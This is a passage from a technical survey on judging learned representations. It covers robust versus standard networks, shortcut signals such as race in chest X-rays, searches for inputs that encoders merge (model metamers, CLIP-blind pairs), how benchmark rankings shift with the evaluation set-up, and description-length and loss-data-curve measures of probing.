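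A fair test would compare these representations with an ordinary frozen one. A robust network that reached an AUC of 0.62 would have lost almost nothing compared with the diagnosis network's 0.64, even though it would be far below the 0.95 of a network trained on race labels.

Detecting altered pictures gives a clearer prediction, because the alteration itself can be the signal. Suppose someone makes an invisible change to a photograph of a dog, and the task is to detect the change. A robust network should give the original and the altered picture nearly the same representation, so they would be hard for a probe to tell apart. An ordinary network can fail too, if the attacker has made the altered dog's representation match that of an unaltered fish picture. But if the attacker did not target that network, the change may leave a trace that the ordinary representation keeps and the robust one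 discards. The same reasoning applies to generated pictures whose faults are too small to see, but not to those with visible faults, such as a sixth finger.

### A signal or a shortcut?

Losing information that people cannot see is a fault only if that information was useful. A feature that predicts the label in one hospital because of how its staff take X-rays may fail in another.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes using causality to separate the features a model should rely on from shortcuts. Features that cause the label stay predictive when conditions change, while shortcuts may not. This criterion fits some tasks better than others. In an X-ray, the disease causes the shadow on the lung, not the other way round, yet a diagnosis should rest on the shadow. The process by which the disease produces the shadow has to stay the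 same between hospitals.

A more practical test is to try the predictor at another institution. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* does this for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted patients' age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Doctors already know that hearts change with age and differ between the sexes, so the networks had real differences to detect. Predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. Further experiments suggested that they relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large collections of patients.

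Recognizing race in chest X-rays is a harder case because it passes the test. Gichoya and colleagues' networks did well on outside datasets, and also when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. However, two hospitals can share a shortcut, for example if both tend to X-ray certain groups of patients in a different position. Sutariya and Petersen cite work from 2024 that found that technical settings, including patient position, contribute strongly to the recognition of race. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses language to describe how two sets of radiology images differ, also attributes the performance largely to non-biological factors.

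This conflicts with Gichoya and colleagues' conclusion that the networks do not depend on proxies. They have strong evidence against the factors they measured, such as body build and disease, which predicted race poorly even in combination. Their evidence is weaker against small, unrecorded differences in exposure or positioning, and they accept that several features together could explain part of the result. But describing how two sets of pictures differ does not measure how much each difference contributes. The cause of the signal is therefore still in dispute.

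Sutariya and Petersen looked for ways to remove the signal while still allowing a diagnosis. They tried cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs and masking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them.

| Preparation | Race, same dataset | Race, other dataset | Diagnosis, same dataset | Diagnosis, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
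| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Cropping reduced the information about race on the other dataset and barely harmed diagnosis, which suggests that diagnosis did not need some of that information. The reduction was modest and did not appear on the dataset used for training. Masking removed more of the information but clearly harmed diagnosis elsewhere.

Whether a representation should keep this signal depends on who uses it. A hospital that wants only a diagnosis would be safer without it. An auditor checking whether a diagnostic system treats racial groups differently may not need it either, because the auditor can ask for the patients' recorded race instead of inferring it from the images.

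The biologist could have the same problem with her photographs of grass and sand. Suppose she took all the pictures on sand with one camera and all those on grass with another. Each camera leaves a faint pattern of noise, and a probe that can detect it will predict the ground perfectly on held-out pictures from the same two cameras. On pictures from a third camera, the probe may do no better than guessing. A robust representation that had discarded the noise would score lower on those held-out pictures but could well be the better choice.

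## How can one find a task on which a representation fails?

Recognising race in X-rays and detecting invisible alterations are tasks that someone thought of first and tested afterwards. A search can also start from the representation. The proof that every lossy representation fails some task starts from two merged inputs, but gives them a label that nobody needs. A practical search replaces that label:

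1. Find inputs that differ but have nearly the same representation.
2. Find a difference between them that matters to someone.
3. Collect more inputs that differ in the same way, label them by that difference, and fit a probe.

For example, if a dog facing left and the same dog facing right have nearly the same representation, the task is to tell which way an animal is facing. A program can find such pairs, but identifying the task that separates them usually takes a person. This second step determines whether the result is a task anybody needs or an artefact of the search.

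### How close is too close?

Two representations rarely match exactly, so we need to know when a near-collision will defeat a probe. Suppose $h_1=R(x_1)$ and $h_2=R(x_2)$ lie 0.01 apart, and a linear probe $w^\top h+b$ should output $+1$ for the first and $-1$ for the second. Subtracting the two outputs gives $w^\top(h_1-h_2)=2$. Since $w^\top v$ is never larger than $\|w\|\,\|v\|$,

$$\|w\|\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\|h_1-h_2\|}=\frac{2}{0.01}=200.$$

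The same limit applies to larger probes in another form, because their output must change at a rate of at least 200 per unit of distance somewhere between the two points.

Weights this large are a problem once training penalises them. If the penalty is $0.001\,\|w\|^2$, weights of length 200 add 40 to the loss, while answering 0 for both inputs gives an average squared error of only 1. The probe that minimises the total loss outputs about $+0.024$ and $-0.024$. Noise is a problem even without a penalty. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each coordinate of the representation, the probe's output varies with a standard deviation of at least 2. The best linear probe then gets the sign wrong about 31% of the time.

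A distance of 0.01 means little on its own, because multiplying the whole representation by 100 would turn it into 1 and enlarge the noise by the same factor. Comparing it with the distance between the representations of two photographs of the same scene is more useful. If a difference that matters moves the representation less than a slight change of lighting does, a probe will struggle to detect it.

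### Growing a collision from noise

The most direct way to find a collision is to construct one, as Engstrom and colleagues did by inverting representations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) turned this into a controlled experiment in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, and model metamers are the equivalent for a network. The researchers started from white noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural picture. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far more closely than those for random pairs of pictures, by three different measures, and the network assigned the result and the original picture to the same class.

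People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got later, and at the last layers their accuracy was close to chance. Many metamers from late layers look like noise, and metamers of networks that recognise spoken words sounded like noise too. Self-supervised networks and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

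The metamer results for robust networks are particularly useful because they measure what people recognise, whereas Engstrom and colleagues left readers to judge their reconstructions by eye. People recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those from standard ones, but training on random changes of the same size did not help. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant). Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network, were equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

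Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from a standard network's late layers, so many of these collisions come from quirks of one network. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. A researcher could therefore use a second network to screen collisions before showing them to people.

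The task that follows from a typical late metamer is telling a photograph from noise. Few people need to do this, since cameras don't produce such metamers, but someone who wants to deceive a system can. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) optimised blank canvases with a few coloured dots until modern image encoders placed them close to a chosen target. Some ranked above natural examples of the target. An image search engine that ranks results by such similarities would have a practical reason to detect these canvases.

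### The search shapes the collisions

A representation merges a vast number of inputs, and each search finds only some of them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), whose lead author later led the study of diffused redundancy, measured how much this matters in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* They started from a noise image and minimised

$$\frac{\|R(x_t)-R(x)\|_2}{\|R(x_t)\|_2}+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x),$$

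where $x_t$ is the target picture. The first term asks for a matching representation, and the regulariser $\mathcal{R}$ expresses a preference among the pictures that match.

The team compared three choices of $\mathcal{R}$. The first, $\mathcal{R}=0$, adds no preference, as in the work of Engstrom and Feather. The second favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. The third, which the team introduced, favours pictures as far as possible from the target under LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual distance. Alignment is the share of results that are closer in LPIPS to the target than to the starting noise.

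| Network | No preference | Natural-looking | Unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, standard | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, robust | 0% | 41% | 1% |

A researcher would conclude that the robust VGG16 shares a fair number of invariances with people if they used only the second search, but almost none if they used only the first. For comparing networks, Nanda and colleagues recommend the search without a preference, because the third search gives nearly all networks low scores.

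The third search is the most relevant to finding failures. It indicates that robust networks also merge pictures that look entirely different, although an unguided search seldom finds them. The reconstructions in the 2019 paper show only that the pictures look alike in the collisions an unguided search finds, so there could still be many other collisions between pictures that look different.

The exact scores are less reliable. LPIPS both guides the third search and scores its results, so the search may partly be exploiting errors in LPIPS. These errors are large even when the search doesn't exploit them. In the plain search on the robust ResNet-50, people matched 99.5% of the results to the target, while LPIPS matched only 54%. The team did not ask people about the results of the third search, though its sample pictures for the robust ResNet-50 look nothing like their targets. *MAME* describes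 an exploration of metamers guided by people's own perceptual feedback, which would avoid relying on a stand-in for human judgment.

The 99.5% figure is consistent with the imperfect recognition that Feather and colleagues found, because their test was harder. Choosing between the target and a field of noise requires only a faint resemblance, which is not enough to name the object.

### Pairs that one network merges and another separates

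Searching real photographs avoids artificial inputs but requires a way to spot pictures that differ. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) used a second network for this. They searched ImageNet and a large web collection for pairs of photographs whose CLIP representations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 representations had one below 0.6. They call these CLIP-blind pairs.

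The researchers then picked out visible details in the pairs that CLIP seemed to have missed and wrote questions about them, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. It tests multimodal language models, which also take in pictures, often through CLIP. A model scores on a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that. GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, got 5.5%. We would expect a score below chance from a representation that merges the two pictures in a pair. When both pictures come with the same question and need opposite answers, a model that can't tell them apart gives the same answer twice,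 so it always gets one wrong and fails the pair.

The team asked GPT-4 to sort the failures into types, and it proposed nine, including direction, counting, viewpoint and written text. They then built a simpler test in which CLIP-style networks match pictures to descriptions, with 15 pairs for each type. The largest network, with about 5 billion parameters, matched 67% of the colour pairs correctly but only 13% of the direction pairs. Across ten networks, more data and larger size clearly helped only with colour and the state of an object. With 15 pairs per type, one pair changes a score by nearly seven percentage points, but no network got more than four of the direction pairs right.

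These tasks are more useful than ones built on noise images. Many applications need to count objects or read a sign, and people chose the questions because the differences were obvious to them. But the scores do not estimate how often CLIP fails, because the search selected pairs on which CLIP was likely to fail. The search also misses pairs that both models merge. Reversing the two thresholds would look for pairs that DINOv2 merges and CLIP separates.

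Newer models do much better. Wizwand's *vision understanding*, an online table of benchmark results, lists GPT-5 first on MMVP with 86.33%. The table doesn't give the scoring rule, but unless the figure averages several runs, it counts individual questions, because 259 correct answers out of 300 is 86.33% and no whole number of the 150 pairs gives that score. The 41 wrong answers could affect 21 to 41 pairs, so GPT-5 would score between 73% and 86% on the original measure, which counts pairs. That is far above the models of 2023 but still below people, and some of the gain could come from training on the benchmark, which has been public since early 2024.

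More recent models still have other blind spots. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which uses different questions, GPT-5.5 scores from 56% to 85% across three broad groups of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores from 66% to 84%.

### A wrong answer need not mean a lost detail

MMVP tests a whole system, so a failure may come from CLIP or from what the language model does with CLIP's output. The thresholds don't rule out the second possibility. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2(0.95)}\approx 0.32$, and a linear probe can separate two such points with weights of length 6.3, far less than the 200 in the earlier example. The search also compared only one CLIP vector per picture, while LLaVA receives 256 vectors for different parts of the picture, and these can differ even when the single vectors are nearly the same.

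Tong and colleagues tested CLIP's role by mixing DINOv2's features into LLaVA and retraining it the same way each time. The last column shows the model's score for following instructions about pictures.

| Features LLaVA received | Pairs correct on MMVP | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Half CLIP, half DINOv2 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| A quarter CLIP, the rest DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
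| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| Both, side by side | 16.7% | 82.8 |

Changing the features more than tripled the score in the best case, so CLIP caused part of the failure. But the system with only DINOv2 features scored only 13.4%, even though the search had selected only pairs that DINOv2 separates. DINOv2's representation may therefore contain details that the language model cannot access.

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024), researchers left the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 unchanged and altered only how the model chose its words, so that it gave more weight to the picture. This raised its MMVP score by 6 points, about as much as adding DINOv2 features did, so some of the missing details must already have been in CLIP's output.

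Another check is to generate a picture from the representation and see which details of the original it reproduces, as *un$^2$CLIP* (2025) does for CLIP. If a left-facing dog comes out facing right, the representation may have lost the direction. However, the generator could also get a detail right by chance. Fitting a probe for direction on many labelled pictures, the third step of the procedure, would be a more direct test.

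### Changing one thing at a time

Someone who already suspects a particular weakness can skip the search for collisions. They can change one known factor in a picture and measure how far the representation moves. By choosing a factor that matters, they have already done the second step.

*Same Space or Not* (2026) applies this to the layout of scenes. Each of its 1,000 questions has four views, one of which contradicts the others because someone has swapped, moved, rotated, mirrored or deleted something, or altered a detail. People found the contradictory view 97% of the time. The researchers tested 17 encoders from the CLIP, DINOv2 and vision transformer families by selecting the view whose representation was least similar on average to the other three. This method picked the contradictory view 17% to 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. For swapped objects, it was right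 5% to 10% of the time.

Scores so far below chance suggest that the encoders respond more to something other than layout. A likely candidate is the camera's position, since moving the camera changes much of the picture, while swapping two objects leaves the same objects in view. The test shows that layout has little influence on overall similarity. The encoders may still retain layout as a faint signal that a probe could amplify, but nobody fitted one.

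In medicine, *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tests vision-language models on rare anatomy, such as a hand with an extra finger. The researchers measured how far the representation of an atypical image lies from that of a typical one. To give that distance a scale, they compared it with the distance between the representations of a typical image and an augmented copy of it. If an extra finger moves the representation less than a harmless augmentation does, a doctor should worry about any system that relies on that representation. The researchers do not claim that the encoder alone causes the models' mistakes, for much the same reasons as with MMVP.

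This method finds only failures that someone has already imagined. It also requires clean edits. If the software that deletes an object leaves a smudge, a representation may respond to the smudge, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it records the object.

### Searching through labels

All of these methods search for inputs and then label them. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the pictures fixed and searches over the labels. It defines a task $\tau$ as any assignment of 0 or 1 to each picture in a collection. Most such tasks are random and have no pattern to learn, so the researchers needed a way to recognise the ones that do.

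Their measure is the agreement score. Take two networks of the same design, start them from different random weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and train both on the pictures labelled by $\tau$. The score is the share of new pictures on which they agree:

$$\mathrm{AS}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{w_1,w_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,f(x;w_1)=f(x;w_2)\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. With random labels, the networks have nothing in common to learn and agree about half of the time. When the labels divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, agreement was around 85%. The score needs no correct labels for the new pictures, which makes it possible to search for tasks that nobody has labelled.

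The search runs one optimisation inside another. One network assigns the labels, and in the inner loop two freshly initialised networks train on them for 50 steps. The outer loop then changes the labelling network's weights in the direction that would have made the two trained networks agree more. Another term in the objective discourages the search from finding the same task repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, the search found 32 tasks with high agreement, and pairs of these tasks overlapped on average hardly more than unrelated labellings would.

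Some of these tasks seemed to depend on colour, with blue sky or water in one class and orange in the other. Others had no obvious description. To show that a task can be learnable but mean nothing to people, Atanov and colleagues built one by hand whose label depends on whether a single pixel has more than a certain amount of green. Networks learned it with 96% accuracy. Their accuracy hardly changed when all the other pixels were replaced with random noise, so the networks had learned the actual rule.

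A robust representation should do badly on the green-pixel task. Altering one colour value is a smaller change than adding the three-pixel speck, so training with the limit that Engstrom and colleagues used would teach a network to ignore such a change. This counts as a failure under the proof's definition, although no one has any use for the task.

The discovered tasks become more useful when combined with ordinary ones. Let $\tau_h$ be a task that people care about and $\tau_d$ a discovered one. The researchers trained a network on the pictures where the two labels agree and tested it on those where they disagree. The network can do well in training by learning either task, and its test accuracy shows which one it learned. On a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy at recognising blond hair fell from 94% with a random split to 42% with this one. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59%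 to 29%. For both collections, the researchers took $\tau_d$ from an untrained network with random weights, whose labels are easy for other networks to learn.

These tests use real images and labels, and only the split between training and test data is artificial. Whether a failure matters depends on the shortcut. A blond-hair detector that relies on background colour could fail in use. If it relies instead on an arbitrary mixture of pixels, it might never be used on data where that mixture leads to the wrong answer.

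Atanov and colleagues searched for tasks that a network can learn from pixels. To find tasks on which a fixed representation fails, their search objective would need a second term. It could reward labellings on which networks trained from pixels agree, and penalise those that a probe on $R(x)$ can also learn. Without further limits, this search would probably return many tasks like the green pixel one. The team steered their own search by giving the labelling network features from contrastive training, which had made them less sensitive to colour. The discovered tasks were then closer to human categories, such as vehicles against various backgrounds. But steering also hides failures, because a search built on features insensitive to colour is unlikely to find a task that depends on colour.

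The experiments also suggest that comparing networks only on familiar tasks can be misleading. The agreement scores of a ResNet-18 and a simpler type of network had a correlation of 0.8 across the human-labelled tasks, but only 0.17 when the researchers included the tasks discovered with the ResNet.

### Automated searches since 2025

Recent tools automate more of the work. *KODA* (2026) compares two representations of the same pictures without using labels. It finds directions along which the representations differ and shows the pictures that best illustrate each difference. For a set of dog pictures, the researchers computed the similarities that CLIP and DINOv2 assign to every pair and subtracted one table from the other. The largest differences were mostly in the similarities between particular breeds. KODA extends the search for CLIP-blind pairs to whole groups of pictures, but a person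 still has to decide whether a difference matters.

*VLTest* (2026) searches for failures of vision-language models using only their inputs and outputs. It cuts a picture into cells, each described by an entry from a fixed visual vocabulary, and replaces one entry wherever it occurs. It also varies the wording of the question. A filter removes changes that would probably alter the right answer, so a change in the model's answer indicates an error. These failures are the opposite of collisions, since the model responds to a difference it should have ignored. To find collisions instead, one could keep only the edits that change the right answer and look for models whose answer stays the same.

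KODA's dog-breed comparison uses two networks that were not specially trained for robustness or agreement with people, and VLTest examines complete vision-language models, so neither shows where robust or human-aligned representations fail. The older metamer experiments included robust networks, but the collisions they produced were synthetic images.

The two-network search seems the easiest to redirect. A researcher could take DINOv2 before and after training on the NIGHTS judgements and collect pairs of real photographs that the original separates and the adjusted version merges. The two versions share an architecture and their original training data, so the pairs would show the effect of the judgements more clearly than pairs found by comparing CLIP with DINOv2. The drop in accuracy on pets suggests that many pairs would show similar dogs of different breeds, a distinction that people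 need. A standard and a robust ResNet-50 would allow the same comparison for adversarial training.

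## How are representations compared across many tasks?

Searching for failures reveals one weakness at a time. People choosing a representation for general use usually run several candidates on a fixed suite of tasks and compare their average scores.

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) introduced VTAB, a suite of image tasks. It defines a good representation as one that adapts to diverse, unseen tasks with few examples, and it controls for differences in architecture and tuning budget. The standard suite for text is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, or MTEB (an embedding represents a whole text as one vector). According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), MTEB fixes the datasets, the kinds of task and the metric for each kind, so that models' scores can be compared directly. Classification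 tasks need a probe, while tasks such as retrieval use the distances between vectors.

If $s(R,t)$ is the score of representation $R$ on task $t$, a suite of $m$ tasks gives

$$\bar s(R)=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}s(R,t).$$

The average depends on the probe, the number of labelled examples and which $m$ tasks the suite contains. Changing any of these can change which representation ranks first.

### How much the rankings move

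The clearest figures on how the evaluation method affects rankings come from encoders for EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) compares 26 encoders on 23 tasks, once with linear probes on the frozen encoder and once with full fine-tuning. Of the 325 pairs of encoders, 80 (24.6%) changed order between the two methods. On single tasks the rate was 37.4%, whereas two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs. Probing the encoder's output without first averaging it made the probes more accurate, but the share of reversed pairs rose from 21.8% to 30.2% across 22 of the tasks.

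Comparisons between image encoders also depend on whether the probe is linear or nonlinear. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compares encoders on grading the inclusions in emeralds from very few examples. Encoders trained on labels or with a contrastive method gave the best linear probes, but an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches became competitive when the probes were nonlinear. Results also depend on where the probe attaches. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 probing runs on 15 vision models, with substantial gains if the best layer and module could be picked in advance.

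Some comparisons use a whole model instead of a probe. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) connected several image encoders to two robot-control models of different sizes. SigLIP had the lowest error on both test suites with the smaller model. With the larger model, a small DINOv2 had the lowest error on one suite, and the best encoder on the other changed with the random seed.

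Which representation does best can depend on the amount of labelled data. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026), some trained encoders beat a generic training-free recipe on recordings of mice, but only with fewer than eight labelled videos. Representation size may explain part of this lead, because a linear classifier fitted on a couple of videos does better with fewer numbers per frame. When cross-validation chose the recipe's size, it picked 32 numbers per frame for two or four videos and 128 for eight or more. The recipe then tied one of the encoders with two videos and beat it with four or more.

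The choice of tasks can matter even within one category. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) uses results from the multilingual version of MTEB, which has over 500 datasets. It groups datasets on which the models' scores were strongly correlated, keeps one randomly chosen dataset from each group, and ranks the models again using 15 ways of combining scores.

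Five of the nine English clustering datasets fell into one group, and the other four each stood alone. A plain average gives the large group five ninths of the weight, while keeping one dataset per group gives it one fifth. If model X scores 0.60 on each of the five and 0.50 on the rest, and model Y scores 0.55 on everything, X leads by 0.556 to 0.550 in the plain average but trails by 0.52 to 0.55 with one dataset per group. Neither weighting is obviously right, since someone who mostly clusters texts like those in the large group might prefer the plain average.

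Even on a fixed list of datasets, a model's rank can depend on the instructions it receives. Many text models take a short instruction along with the text, and MTEB scores each model with a single instruction per task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, wrote about 40 instructions for each of 11 datasets and tested them on six fairly small models. One model rose from fifth place to third when it received its best instructions and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first when it received its best instructions and the others received their worst. The second result is only an upper limit on manipulation, because no developer controls a rival's instructions, but the first could happen by accident.

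*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrites the test texts, for example by expanding or summarising them, and compares the model rankings before and after. The average Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, was 0.555 on English. Without ties, this means about 22% of pairs switched order. On multilingual data the correlation was 0.761, or about 12% of pairs.

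Benchmark suites can still reveal large differences between models. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found a few models that stayed strong under nearly every variation, such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B on classification in all five languages they studied closely. But a half-point lead in average score is weak evidence that a model is better outside the particular set-up tested.

### The cost of sending the labels

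A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much data, or how large a probe, was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for both by treating probing as a communication problem. A sender and a receiver both have the representations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels.

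Without learning, sending one of $K$ possible labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p(y\mid h)$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p(y\mid h)$ bits, which is the probe's logarithmic loss. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total number of bits must also account for the probe.

The online code does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block more cheaply, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If the blocks end at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$ and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

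$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j).$$

The code is short if the probe learns from few examples, because the later blocks are then cheap. The variational code instead charges for the probe's weights directly. Let $\alpha$ be a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand and $\beta$ the distribution after training. The cost is

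$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(y_j\mid h_j).$$

The first term measures how far training had to move the weights and how precisely it had to fix them.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose layer 0 represents each word without its context. They used a part-of-speech task and a control task, which gives every word a random tag that the probe can only memorise.

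| Layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, part of speech | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Sending the part-of-speech labels without any learning would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 0, the code for random tags was 1.7 times as long as the code for the real ones, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random tags better than grammar. Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy, and which one scored higher depended on the random seed, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

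The same contrast held across probe sizes. On layer 0, the random tags scored better on accuracy in eight of ten probe settings, but never on code length. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

### Two curves that cross

Description length still depends on how many labels are sent. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with a loss-data curve. The curve plots a probe's average loss on new data, $L(n)$, against the number of labelled examples it was trained on, $n$.

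For example, representation P might have a flat curve at 0.3 bits from the first example on. Representation Q's curve might stay at 1 bit, no better than guessing a fair coin, for the first 100 examples, then drop to 0.1 bits and stay there. The curves cross just after 100 examples, so P is better with fewer labels and Q is better with more.

A simple example from Whitney and colleagues produces curves of roughly this shape. Each input is $d$ random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. One representation is a noisy copy of the label. If the copy is right 95% of the time, its loss is about 0.3 bits however many examples there are. The other representation is the raw input. Far fewer than $d$ examples are too few to identify the secret subset, but with $d$ linearly independent examples, solving a system of equations gives it exactly. For $d=100$, the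 chance that 110 random examples are not enough is below one in a thousand.

Every measure so far describes some part of the curve. Accuracy on a test set corresponds to its height at one value of $n$. Description length is the area under it up to $n$. If $n$ grows without limit, the height approaches the loss that, for a fixed family of probes, defines usable information. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss instead. The user states a tolerance $\varepsilon$, meaning the loss at which the task counts as solved. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the number of examples needed to get there, and the surplus description length is the area between the curve and the tolerance:

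$$\varepsilon\text{SC}=\min\{n: L(n)\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \text{SDL}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\,L(n)-\varepsilon\big).$$

For the two imagined curves, the measures give:

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 50 examples | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Loss with 300 examples | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Description length of 300 labels | 90 bits | 120 bits |
| Description length of 1,000 labels | 300 bits | 190 bits |
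| Examples needed for a loss of 0.2 | Never reached | 101 |
| Surplus description length at 0.2 | Infinite | 80 bits |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.4 | 1 | 101 |

A probe trained on all three hundred of the biologist's pictures does better with Q, but P has the shorter description length because that measure also counts the errors of probes trained on only the first hundred. She should compare P and Q by the loss at 300 pictures, and Whitney and colleagues agree that this can be the right measure when the amount of data is fixed. Their own measures suit someone who can buy more labels and wants to know how many to buy.

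Curves measured on real data also cross. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the code of an autoencoder trained on the digits.

| Representation | Loss, 60 examples | Loss, 31,936 examples | Description length, 60 examples | Description length, 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
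|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | 94 | 4,898 | More than 31,936 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 123 | 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 147 | 5,002 | 31,936 |

The autoencoder ranks first with 60 examples and last with 31,936. With 60 examples, sample complexity doesn't rank the representations and shows only that each needs more than 60. This caution is useful because all three probes still perform poorly with so few examples. On ELMo, description length ranked layer 0 first with 461 examples and layer 1 first with 474,838. Voita and Titov found description length stable when they changed the probe or the random seed, but they used whole datasets, so their finding doesn't conflict with this change in ranking.

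Fixing a tolerance means choosing an acceptable loss instead of a training set size, and the ranking still depends on that choice. At a tolerance of 0.75 instead of 0.1, the autoencoder would rank first on the digits, because it reaches that loss within 60 examples and the other two do not. But a tolerance is easier to justify, since people often know what error they can accept, whereas the size of a benchmark's training set is usually arbitrary. The ranking also depends on the probe. In the secret-subset example, the raw bits rank first only if the probe can solve systems of equations. A logistic probe generally can't learn the rule from them with any number of examples, just as it couldn't learn XOR.

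### A distribution over every task

Loss-data curves describe one task at a time. A suite of $m$ tasks in effect gives each of them a probability of $1/m$ and every other task a probability of zero. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, argue that even dozens of datasets cover a tiny part of what people use a popular model for, and that building a new benchmark can take months of expert labelling. They instead use a probability distribution over all possible tasks on a set of inputs, which they call a task prior.

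The first step is to rewrite a task as a graph in which every two of the $n$ inputs with the same label are joined. In symbols, $G_{ij}=1$ if inputs $i$ and $j$ share a label and $0$ otherwise. The graph leaves out the labels' names, so "dog or cat" and "cat or dog" are the same task.

A representation becomes a table of the same shape, its kernel matrix $M$, in which $M_{ij}$ is the similarity between the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. Patel and Balestriero centre this table so that every row adds up to zero. The score of the representation on the task is then

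$$\mathrm{Tr}(MG)=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}G_{ij},$$

the total similarity between inputs that share a label.

For one particular kernel, this score determines exactly how well a linear probe can fit the labels. Let $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of the centred features, so that $VV^\top$ records which directions the features span but not their scale. If $h_i$ is the representation of input $i$ and $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of its label and zeros elsewhere, then

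$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac1n\sum_i\|Wh_i+b-y_i\|^2=c-\frac1n\,\mathrm{Tr}(VV^\top G),$$

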